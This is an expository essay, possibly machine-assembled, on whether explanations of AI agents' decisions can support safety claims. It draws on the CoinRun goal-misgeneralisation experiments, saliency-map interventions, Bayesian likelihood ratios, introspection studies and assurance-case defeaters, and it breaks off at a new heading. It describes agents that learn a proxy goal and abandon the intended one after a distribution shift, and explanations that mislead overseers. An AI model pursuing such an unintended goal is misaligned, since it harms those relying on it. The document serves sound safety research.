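# Whether Explanations of an Agent's Decisions Can Show That It Is Safe, and How to Test Such Claims

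## The idea that an agent which can be explained is safe

An artificial agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a controller that runs a building's heating, and a language model that issues commands on a computer. An explanation of an agent is a human-readable account of why it chose some action, or of how it chooses in general. People who build, buy or regulate agents often treat such an account as a sign of safety. They reason that someone who can read why an agent acts as it does can also tell how it will act in situations where nobody has tried it yet. An explanation-based safety claim is a safety claim that relies at least partly on such an account.

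Here, an agent is safe over a stated range of situations if it does no unacceptable harm in any of them, including those that nobody tested. Anyone who claims that an agent is safe must specify which harms are unacceptable and which situations the claim covers. For example, a delivery robot might be safe on dry pavements and dangerous on ice, so nobody can check a claim that it is safe without knowing whether the claim covers icy conditions.

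### Training by reward, and what tests miss

An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a large set of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can simply read as instructions. Reinforcement learning is a common way to set these numbers. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) describes an agent that starts in a state s, takes an action a, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy, written π, to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. Many training methods also produce a value function V(s), an estimate of the reward still to come from state s. Engineers call the part of the network that picks actions the actor and the part that estimates value the critic, and the actor's choices can conflict with the critic's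 estimates.

No one installs a goal at any point in this procedure. Training favours a policy because it scores well in the training situations, and very different policies can score equally well there.

The obvious way to check whether an agent is safe is to run it many times and count the harms. If it does no harm in 10,000 independently drawn situations, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations of that sort. But this bound holds only while the kinds of situations and their frequencies stay the same, and they usually change. The agent may encounter new places, new users, or familiar objects in combinations that the testers never saw. Such a change is called a distribution shift, and a clean test record from before the shift puts no bound on failures after it.

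### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how wide this gap can be. Researchers built it to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand between them, and touching one is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a seed number, so testers can always create new ones.

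In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 game levels where a coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 and everything else was worth 0. The trained agent played these levels well, and anyone watching would have said it was going for the coin. Then the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

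Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and expressed the result in symbols. Let R be the reward that the designers intended (get the coin) and R′ the reward that fits the agent's behaviour (get to the right-hand end). Let E be the training levels and E′ the levels with a moved coin. On E, the best policies for R and R′ are the same, so the trained policy π matches both. On E′ they differ, and π matches only the policy for R′. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills after the shift but applies them to a different goal. Since R and R′ agree on every level in E, a tester who draws levels only from E could never find out which one the agent had learned.

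The standard agent's success rate in the repeat is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a crude policy that just keeps moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because a character crossing the whole level often runs into the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They were promoting their own company's remedy, so they had a reason to want the standard agent to look bad. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy that could not see the coin, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have had a weak influence on the agent, but it plainly did not determine where the agent went.

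Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, since the two look identical when the wall is solid. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" fits the actor better than "go to the wall". The critic had learned something different. Across 950 images, its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor walked straight past that point. So even someone who correctly understood what the critic valued would have been wrong about where the agent would go.

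Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. But someone first has to notice that the coin is always at the right-hand end in training. That is easy in a game with one coin but harder in a hospital or on a road, where there are a very large number of such coincidences. An explanation is attractive largely because it might show which of them the agent relies on.

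Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already explained a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). In a network that failed only about 1 level in 200, they found a feature that responded to coins and raised the value estimate, as one would expect of an agent trying to reach coins. But when members of Langosco's team ran the published model on levels with a moved coin, it too went to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin on the way. Hilton and colleagues had not predicted that it would seek out the moved coin. They had warned that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which makes it hard to divide credit between them. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same effect.

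### Forms of explanation

Hilton and colleagues offered one of several kinds of explanation, which differ in how much of the agent they cover. Some, called local explanations, concern a single decision. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the parts that most affect the agent's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, record how much the output changes, and repeat across the image. A counterfactual example is a slightly altered version of the situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières reproduces two that were generated to show what would have made an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man move left instead of right. Ms. Pac-Man is missing from one of the two screens, so that screen is not useful as an explanation. A written reason is one or more sentences in ordinary language. Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, mentions a bird classifier that can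 justify the label "toucan" with a caption about the huge, colourful bill. Language models now produce pages of such text before they act.

Other explanations are global, meaning they concern the policy as a whole. A policy summary is a small set of clips or key moments chosen to show a viewer how the agent generally behaves. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for example, uses the agent's own value estimates to pick out important states, then shows what led up to them and what followed. Researchers can also approximate a network with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions (such as "is there an obstacle within two squares?") fitted to imitate the network's actions. Some instead train the tree itself as the policy, so the explanation and the agent are the same object. A description of internal activity sets out what parts of the network respond to and how they affect the output, as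 with the coin feature above. It can be local or global, depending on whether it covers one moment or the network's general workings.

The division between local and global explanations matters because a safety claim covers a range of situations, while a local explanation covers only one. A thousand heat maps are evidence about a thousand moments that somebody chose. A global explanation has the right scope, but it leaves out detail to achieve it. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that if an explanation of a network were complete, it could replace the network.

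Saulières counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions, although harm often builds up over a sequence. *STACHE* (2025), which describes a newer local method, also distinguishes trees or programs distilled from a whole policy from saliency maps or counterfactuals for single decisions. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field, only 55 included a study with users.

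### Where the idea came from

The link between understanding and safety is older than machine learning. Engineers in many fields have theories of why a design works and can predict how it will fail before anyone builds it, so they do not rely on trials alone. John Fox, a researcher on medical AI, wanted the same for intelligent software. In 2000 he and a co-author urged developers to ask whether their systems "work for good reasons" as well as whether they work.

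Expert systems, which were programs that reasoned with hand-written if-then rules, seemed well placed to meet that demand. Among the best known was MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating infections and could display the rules behind its advice. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter in a 1984 book on MYCIN, Scott, Clancey and colleagues justified this feature by saying that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. But people can accept an unsafe program, so their acceptance doesn't show that the program is safe.

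MYCIN also showed early on that a readable rule may convey little. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, William Clancey (1993) recalls that in 1975, the year he joined the project, he wrote an essay on why one short rule about giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children was so hard to understand. The rule was plainly worded but omitted the medical reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth, so a reader could not tell from the rule when a doctor should override it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the longer study that followed, argued that such rules rest on underlying models of disease, and that the system would be easier to understand and modify if its builders spelled those models out.

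Neural networks made the problem worse, since they had no rules to read. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, brought these ideas together in a post called *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The post, which also quotes Fox, summarises what it calls a "common view" that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system and that being able to inspect the system allows further methods of verification, but that the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. This is a more modest claim than "transparent, therefore safe", because people still have to use those methods to check the system.

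MIRI attached three caveats that still hold up. First, a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it is far from clear which is easier at 100,000. Second, labels such as "logic-based" may not predict transparency at all, since engineers can write the same model in either style. Third, some of a system's apparent clarity may come from the interface people use to inspect it. The coloured overlays on CoinRun are a fair example of why that matters.

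Explainable AI became a well-funded field in 2017, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a four-year programme with eleven teams developing the technology. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha concede that the reasoning traces of the old expert systems fell short of what users needed. They set a more ambitious aim, defining explainable AI partly as AI systems that can convey to their users "how they will behave in the future". The same year, Davey reported the computer scientist Dan Weld's view that understanding and trusting machines is "the key problem to solve" in AI safety. In 2024, Chung and colleagues described a general consensus that more explainability contributes to greater safety. They thought the methods did not yet justify this consensus, and that laws based on it might reward superficial compliance.

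### Three versions of the claim

People who say that explanation makes agents safe may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The boldest claim, that an agent is safe if people can explain it, is false when taken literally. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample, because "it moves right" is a good explanation of its behavior and it still runs past the coin. The claim becomes worth discussing once it requires the explanation to be accurate, to hold across the whole stated range, and to describe conduct that does no unacceptable harm. Hardly anyone defends the literal form, though *xSRL* (2024) comes close when it calls safety "a product of explainability". Under the DARPA definition, a system is explainable only if its users understand how it will behave in future. Explainability then bears directly on safety, but nobody can call a system explainable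 until they have tested those users' predictions.

Others hold that no one should call an agent safe unless its decisions can be explained. Nusser, a safety researcher whom MIRI quotes, argued in 2009 that safety-related applications need transparent solutions that domain experts can validate, because nobody can prove that a black box will perform well on every possible input. This goes too far as a general rule, since a factory can make an inscrutable robot arm safe with a fence and a weak motor. The claim is most plausible where safety has to come from the agent's own choices and there are too many possible situations to test.

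The most modest version of the idea is that explanations help people find and fix faults, and there is already decent evidence for this. Hilton and colleagues traced individual failures of their agent to causes such as a moving enemy that briefly hid a buzzsaw from view. They also checked their account by removing the feature of the network that seemed to detect buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure barely changed. (The altered agent was not fully blind to buzzsaws, since the unaltered agent lost 32.20% of levels to them when they were made invisible.) Yet the case of the moved coin involved the same researchers, tools and agent. Explanations that are only sometimes right can still be useful for finding faults, because each one suggests a possible cause that can then be tested on the agent itself. Someone who offers an explanation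 as grounds for safety in untested situations has no such test to fall back on, so the explanation must be right about those situations.

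## What has to hold for an explanation to count as evidence of safety

To rely on an explanation for safety in untested situations, a person has to get from "this account of the agent is reassuring" to "the agent will do no unacceptable harm there". That step depends on five conditions:

1. The explanation is faithful, which means that it names what actually drives the agent's decisions.
2. The explanation predicts behaviour, so that someone who has it can say what the agent will do on new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability.
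3. The explanation still holds in the situations that matter, namely all those the safety claim covers, however unlike the tested ones they may be.
4. The behaviour it describes is safe by a stated standard.
5. The reader can tell when an explanation describes something unsafe.

### How each condition can fail alone

The CoinRun agent, which seemed to seek the coin but actually moved right, can illustrate all five. In this example, leaving a reachable coin behind counts as an unacceptable harm, as if the agent were a rescue robot and the coin an injured person.

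Suppose first that the safety claim covers only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and that the explanation is "the agent goes for the coin". This explanation correctly predicts the agent's route on every new level of that kind, and any reader can see that the route is safe. The explanation is still unfaithful, because the agent is not pursuing the coin. This mistake does no harm while the safety claim stays that narrow, since the claim is still true. But an unfaithful explanation gives no reason to extend the claim to levels of another kind.

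A faithful explanation may still give too little detail to predict what the agent will do. A heat map might correctly mark a buzzsaw as the main influence on the agent's last move, in familiar and unfamiliar levels alike, but a reader still couldn't tell whether the agent will jump over the next buzzsaw or wait for it to pass. The explanation "It moves right" has a milder form of this weakness, because the agent still bumps into some moved coins by accident and no one can tell from the explanation which ones.

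Some researchers treat these two conditions as one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and tests this by comparing the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. This gives researchers something to measure, but on the training levels of CoinRun the false explanation predicts just as well as the true one, which is a reason to keep the conditions separate.

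For the third condition, suppose the harm to avoid is hitting an obstacle, and the explanation is "it moves right and jumps over obstacles in its way". This explanation could be faithful and predict well on every level the game's generator produces. But if a designer adds an obstacle drawn in an unfamiliar style, the network may not detect it, and the agent may run into it.

The explanation "It moves right whether or not the coin is there" meets every condition except the fourth. It is faithful, it still holds in levels where the coin has been moved, and any reader can see that it means leaving coins behind. The reader therefore learns from it that the agent is unsafe. But that verdict depends on the standard, because someone who cared only about the character's survival could approve the same agent based on the same explanation.

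The last condition can fail even when the agent is safe. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that kept learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved, and they show it going back for a coin where the standard agent stays stuck. Suppose it always went back for the coin, and someone described it with a perfectly faithful decision tree of 10,000 branches. A reader who couldn't follow the tree might correctly approve the agent, but would have approved the standard agent's tree just as readily, so the approval is no evidence that the agent is safe.

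Checking this last condition means testing the reader. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that anyone who decides whether to deploy an advanced AI system should first show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker should also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues propose this because AI can now write coherent safety documents that no human understands. They drew up such tests for two scenarios, one of which involves a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

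### How much a reassuring explanation should count

In practice nobody can be certain that all five conditions hold, so it helps to ask how much more probable this reassuring explanation is if the agent is safe than if it is not. The answer is a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives its effect:

odds of safe to unsafe, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this explanation if safe ÷ chance of this explanation if unsafe)

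Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe, so the chance that an agent is unsafe is 10% before anyone reads an explanation. If a method gives reassuring explanations for 95% of safe agents and 80% of unsafe ones, 855 safe agents and 80 unsafe agents get one. About 8.6% of those 935 agents are unsafe, so the reader has learned very little. If the method instead gives reassuring explanations for only 5% of unsafe agents, 855 safe agents and 5 unsafe ones get one, and the chance that such an agent is unsafe falls to about 0.6%. The likelihood ratio, which is the rate of reassuring explanations among safe agents divided by the rate among unsafe ones, is about 1.2 in the first case and 19 in the second.

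Both methods give the same results for safe agents, so a developer who tests a method only on agents that behave well cannot tell whether its ratio is 1.2 or 19. Finding out requires testing the method on agents already known to be unsafe, which is the purpose of planted-fault trials.

For clips of a CoinRun agent on its training levels, the ratio is close to 1. The clips look much the same whether the agent seeks the coin or moves right, so even a viewer who finds them reassuring should not become more confident that the agent is safe. The network that Hilton's team studied had a coin-detecting feature, but the agent also ran past coins that had been moved. The ratio for that feature is harder to estimate, because nobody has counted how often such features appear in agents that seek the coin or in agents that move right.

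Ten reassuring heat maps from the weak method would bring the chance that the agent is unsafe down to about 2% if each were independent of the rest. They usually aren't, because whatever made the method miss the fault in one case is likely to make it miss the fault in the others, so extra explanations usually lower the chance by less than this.

It also matters who picks the explanation. Suppose any one attempt with the strong method has a 5% chance of producing a reassuring explanation for an unsafe agent. A developer who makes 20 independent attempts and publishes the best will have a reassuring explanation for 64% of unsafe agents. Publishing one then lowers the chance that the agent is unsafe only from 10% to about 6.7%, but a reader who saw just the published explanation would think the chance was 0.6%.

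Safety engineers already score evidence in a similar way. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety arguments, recommends "confirmation measures" of how strongly evidence supports a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that the score a claim needs will depend on its use, for example how safety-critical the system is. For most explanation methods, the harder problem is that nobody has good figures from which to calculate a score.

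### Why bad news counts for more

Since a safety claim covers every situation in its range, a single harmful run refutes it. An explanation that suggests a fault can point a tester to such a run. If the explanation suggests that the agent ignores coins, the tester can move a coin and see whether the agent runs past it. If it does, the safety claim is false, whether or not the explanation was faithful. An explanation that shows no fault can't be confirmed with a single test, because the tester would have to check every situation in the range.

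An alarming explanation can still be wrong. In the example above, 5% of safe agents get an alarming explanation. With the strong method, that means 45 false alarms alongside 95 true ones, so about a third of the alarming explanations concern safe agents. With the weak method, more than two thirds do (45 of 65). The asymmetry depends on being able to run the agent in the situation that the explanation points to. Where that is too dangerous or expensive, as it might be for a fault that appears only during a power-station emergency, an alarming explanation, like a reassuring one, is only evidence to be weighed by its likelihood ratio.

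### Why a plausible reason is weak evidence

A reader who doesn't know these ratios will probably judge the explanation by whether it sounds right. Psychologists have studied how reliable such judgments are when people explain their own choices.

The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In a study disguised as a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

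In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the linked answers, such as Tide for "ocean-moon", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

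Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one of them like a pendulum. The psychologist Norman Maier gave stuck participants a hint by casually setting a cord swinging, and most then solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Before giving some participants this hint, Maier showed them a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

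Nisbett and Wilson explain these results by proposing that people report what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than recalling how they decided. These reports are correct only when the real cause happens to be plausible. If this is right, plausibility is least useful for detecting the causes that safety reviewers worry about, because nobody would think to suggest them. One example is a habit of moving right in an agent that everyone assumes is seeking a coin.

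The experiments do not show how often people are wrong in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They add that they were no better at predicting which factors would matter than their participants were at reporting them.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in at most 26% when every later sign of suspicion is counted. The researchers call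 this effect choice blindness.

The reasons people gave matter more here than the missed swaps. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those given for real choices and those given for choices the person had never made. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so people sometimes gave their true reason despite the swap. But confidence and detail would not have helped anyone tell which reasons followed a swap, because the likelihood ratio would have been about 1. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, later repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

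Both lines of research have drawn serious criticism. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argued that the researchers in the stocking experiment asked participants about the wrong cause. People usually look along a row from left to right. If they follow the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last", they will choose the right-most of four identical pairs and be correct to say that they were judging quality. Position affected only the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare calling it an unconscious influence to saying that someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one was swayed by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical objection, that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

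A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review adds that because the stockings were identical, people had no good reason to choose one over another, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. On this view, the experiment provides little evidence about cases where people do have reasons.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) challenge choice blindness in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran two computerised versions of the task with 64 participants, measured their pupils, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants picked out 135 of the 206 swaps (65.5%) that they had not reported during the task. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they reported the swap. Many said they had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the experiment.

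The pooled figure combines very different results. With colour photographs, participants later identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, but with faces, which are closer to the original experiment, they identified only 29%. Grassi and colleagues concede that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, and that memory afterwards is an indirect measure of noticing at the time.

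This criticism, however, gives little reason to trust explanations more. Ten participants in the photograph version never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and eight of them said afterwards that they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it was not the one they had picked, they were less blind to their own choices than the original experiment suggested, but the reasons they gave when asked were still false.

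The best evidence in favour of self-report comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they had worked out from the choices. The correlation within each participant averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44, on average, for homes.

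Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers did worse than the choosers, which suggests that the choosers had some inside knowledge and were not just inferring their reasons from what they had done. But the choosers' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had, predicted who would be accurate.

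Something similar may be true of language models. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that models can describe with some accuracy the weights they have learned to give different attributes when making decisions. It also reports that training improves these descriptions, and that the improvement carries over to other decisions.

So the human evidence does not support dismissing self-explanations in general. People can be very accurate about ordinary choices between options that really differ. But in all of these studies, nobody could tell which reports were accurate just by reading them. Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices per person and a mathematical model to tell. An agent's explanation needs a comparable check against the agent's behaviour, however sensible it sounds.

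### Whether a safety claim is a claim to knowledge

A person who calls an agent safe might only be stating a belief. Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that when a structured argument and evidence support the statement, it is a claim to knowledge, though it may still prove false. Their running example is a system that predicts when an intensive care patient is ready to come off a ventilator.

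A claim that an agent is safe combines a factual part with a value judgement about what standard counts as safe. If one engineer reports that a lift's cables can bear 100 times the load, and another replies that nobody should call a lift safe below 1,000 times, the second engineer accepts the measurement but disputes the standard. An explanation of an agent can help only with the factual part, so the standard needs its own condition.

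To count as knowledge, on their account, a belief must also come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Here, a reliable process has to separate safe agents from unsafe ones, because a method can be right most of the time simply because most agents are safe. In the earlier example, 91% of the agents that got a reassuring explanation from the weak method were safe, but so were 90% of all 1,000 agents. A person who approved every agent without reading anything would be right nearly as often as someone who trusted the method.

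The requirement does rule out lucky guesses. Someone who approves the CoinRun agent for the training levels because "it goes for the coin" is right that it will get the coin there, but their reason is false, and they would have been just as confident about levels where the agent fails.

A regulator arguably doesn't need to know that an agent is safe and can work with a probability instead. A 0.6% chance of being unsafe might be acceptable for a game but not for a ventilator. The choice between knowledge and probability makes little practical difference, because a probability also has to change when the facts do, and in either case the person making the claim should be able to say what would change it.

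Engineers call such a thing a defeater. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) defines defeaters as attacks on a particular claim or piece of evidence in a safety argument. Kaas and Habli suggest that moving the ventilator system to another hospital, or letting untrained staff use it, may be enough to undermine the claim.

Some defeaters of an explanation-based claim show that the agent is unsafe, as when it runs past a moved coin. Others show only that the explanation no longer supports the claim. For example, the developers may have retrained the agent since they explained it, the explanation method may turn out to produce the same heat map for a network with scrambled numbers, or the reviewer who approved the explanation may have later approved one for an agent with a known fault. Any of these would remove the support that the explanation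 had added, so in the worked example the chance that the agent is unsafe would go back to 10%.

*Assurance 2.0* recommends actively searching for defeaters and recording them, because people who want a system to pass tend to notice the evidence in its favour. But counting defeaters is a poor measure of success. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score, the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, and points out that nobody has defined how much confidence each one should add. A score of nine out of ten does not show how serious the unresolved defeater is, and a team can get a perfect score by resolving a few easy defeaters and not looking for more.

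### A template for a testable claim

A claim that a test can refute has five parts. The example is the claim someone would make if they believed the CoinRun agent sought the coin.

| Part | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The exact version of the policy | The policy as it stood after 200 million training steps, with no later changes |
| Situations | Everything that the claim covers | Levels from the same generator, with the coin in any spot the agent can reach |
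| Predicted behaviour | What the explanation implies, in terms that a tester can observe | The agent leaves its usual path, and turns back if necessary, to get the coin |
| Safety standard | What counts as unacceptable harm | Reaching the end of a level without the coin |
| Refuting result | The observation that would end the claim | One level in which the agent does so |

The standard mentions reaching the end because Langosco and colleagues separately count levels where the agent dies or gets stuck, as failures of capability. An agent could be seeking the coin and still be killed by a buzzsaw on the way. If deaths matter too, the standard needs a separate requirement for them, and "it goes for the coin" is no evidence that the agent meets it.

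The predicted behaviour has to differ from what a rival explanation would predict. Here, the useful levels are those where an agent that just moves right would miss the coin. The standard agent in the trial by Armstrong and colleagues failed to get a randomly placed coin in about four levels out of ten, so the claim that it seeks the coin would probably have failed within the first few levels.

Passing the test does not prove the claim. Even if an agent has no misses on 300 independently drawn levels, its miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. People who are willing to accept some rate of failure should put that rate in the standard, and the claim is then refuted by a certain number of misses rather than by a single miss. If the standard allows one miss in 100 levels, for instance, seven or more misses in 300 would be strong evidence against the claim, since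 an agent that just met the standard would have that many only about 3% of the time.

The developer should fill in all five parts before the test. Otherwise, after a failure, the developer can easily defend the claim that "the agent goes for the coin" by adding that it does so only when the coin is in its usual place.

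## Testing whether the explanation names what drives the agent

The direct way to find out whether an explanation is faithful is to change the thing it names as the cause and see what the agent does. Suppose a heating controller turns off a boiler, and the explanation is that the room was empty. A tester would go through four steps:

1. Restate the explanation as a claim about a cause: the reading from the occupancy sensor made the controller turn the boiler off.
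2. Write down what should happen if that cause changes. Here, the controller should leave the boiler on when the sensor reports that someone is in the room.
3. Change the sensor reading, and keep everything else that the controller receives as it was.
4. Compare the result with the prediction and with a control, such as an equally large change to a reading that the explanation leaves out (humidity, say).

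The test needs a control because some agents react to almost any disturbance. If the controller also leaves the boiler on when only the humidity changes, the test has not shown that it responds to occupancy in particular. Researchers call these deliberate changes interventions. Watching the controller in normal use is a poor substitute, because rooms tend to be empty at the same hours each day, and a controller that followed the clock would look the same as one that responded to occupancy.

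### How often anyone runs the test

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. In 11 of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Every claim treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

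All three of those claims were that an agent had a weakness. Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. A Space Invaders agent shot from the left-hand end, a tactic that suited the enemy formation, and it kept doing so after researchers inverted the formation. In Seaquest, a submarine game, an agent seemed to ignore its oxygen gauge, and further runs confirmed that it died mainly of suffocation. Nobody had run a comparable experiment on any of the claims that an agent was using a sensible strategy, which are the claims a safety case would need.

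Some of the claims were untestable as worded. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. No experiment can refute that until someone specifies what misunderstanding would look like in the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form of words:

{a set of concepts} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

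The main example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. People often say that trained agents learn to aim at "tunnels" through the bricks, which let the ball reach the top rows. In the recommended form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. A tester can check this by moving the tunnel and watching where the agent aims the ball.

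### Changing the game instead of the picture

Blurring or masking pixels to make a saliency map is already a kind of intervention. But the game never displays a blurred patch, so the network may respond oddly for that reason alone. Blurring the ball also differs from moving or removing it, so the result is hard to translate into a statement about the game.

Atrey and colleagues call a change to the pixels alone a distortion. They prefer interventions they call "semantics-preserving", which change the state of the game but leave the concept of interest intact. For instance, mirroring the whole Breakout screen moves the tunnel but leaves it a tunnel. They warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant things too. Teleporting the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. To change only what they intended, they used Toybox, a version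 of some Atari games in which researchers can set each object's position and then let the game draw the screen as usual. They trained agents on two of these games and tested three claims, using three types of saliency map.

In the Breakout test, the researchers slid the bricks sideways. If the bright area on the map marked the tunnel, it should have stayed about as bright wherever the tunnel went. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The pattern still depended on location. This is good evidence that the bright area doesn't show that the agent has spotted a tunnel. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the researchers measured the brightness of the map and not where the agent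 sent the ball.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers froze the displayed score, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent performed worse, to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness followed almost the same pattern over time as before. With object-based maps, which mask one object at a time, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.041 and 0.274, so changes in brightness accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much the agent's performance fell.

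The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent's play, which is surprising and useful to learn. But it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or about to die, so a reader could not tell from it how the score affected play.

The last test concerned the researchers' observation that enemies near the player seemed brighter on the maps. They had inferred that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the maps made by blurring did show a weak link for all five enemies, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away themselves, four of the five correlations became indistinguishable from zero, and the fifth was −0.13. The object-based maps showed no consistent link even in ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues summarise these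 results as an absence of correlation, which leaves out the more instructive finding that the link in the blurring maps existed in ordinary play and mostly disappeared when the researchers controlled the enemies' distance.

They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but cannot establish them. The study covers two simple games and one training algorithm, so it doesn't show how often such maps mislead in general. But three plausible readings of the maps, including a very popular one, were not supported when tested.

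### Scrambling the network

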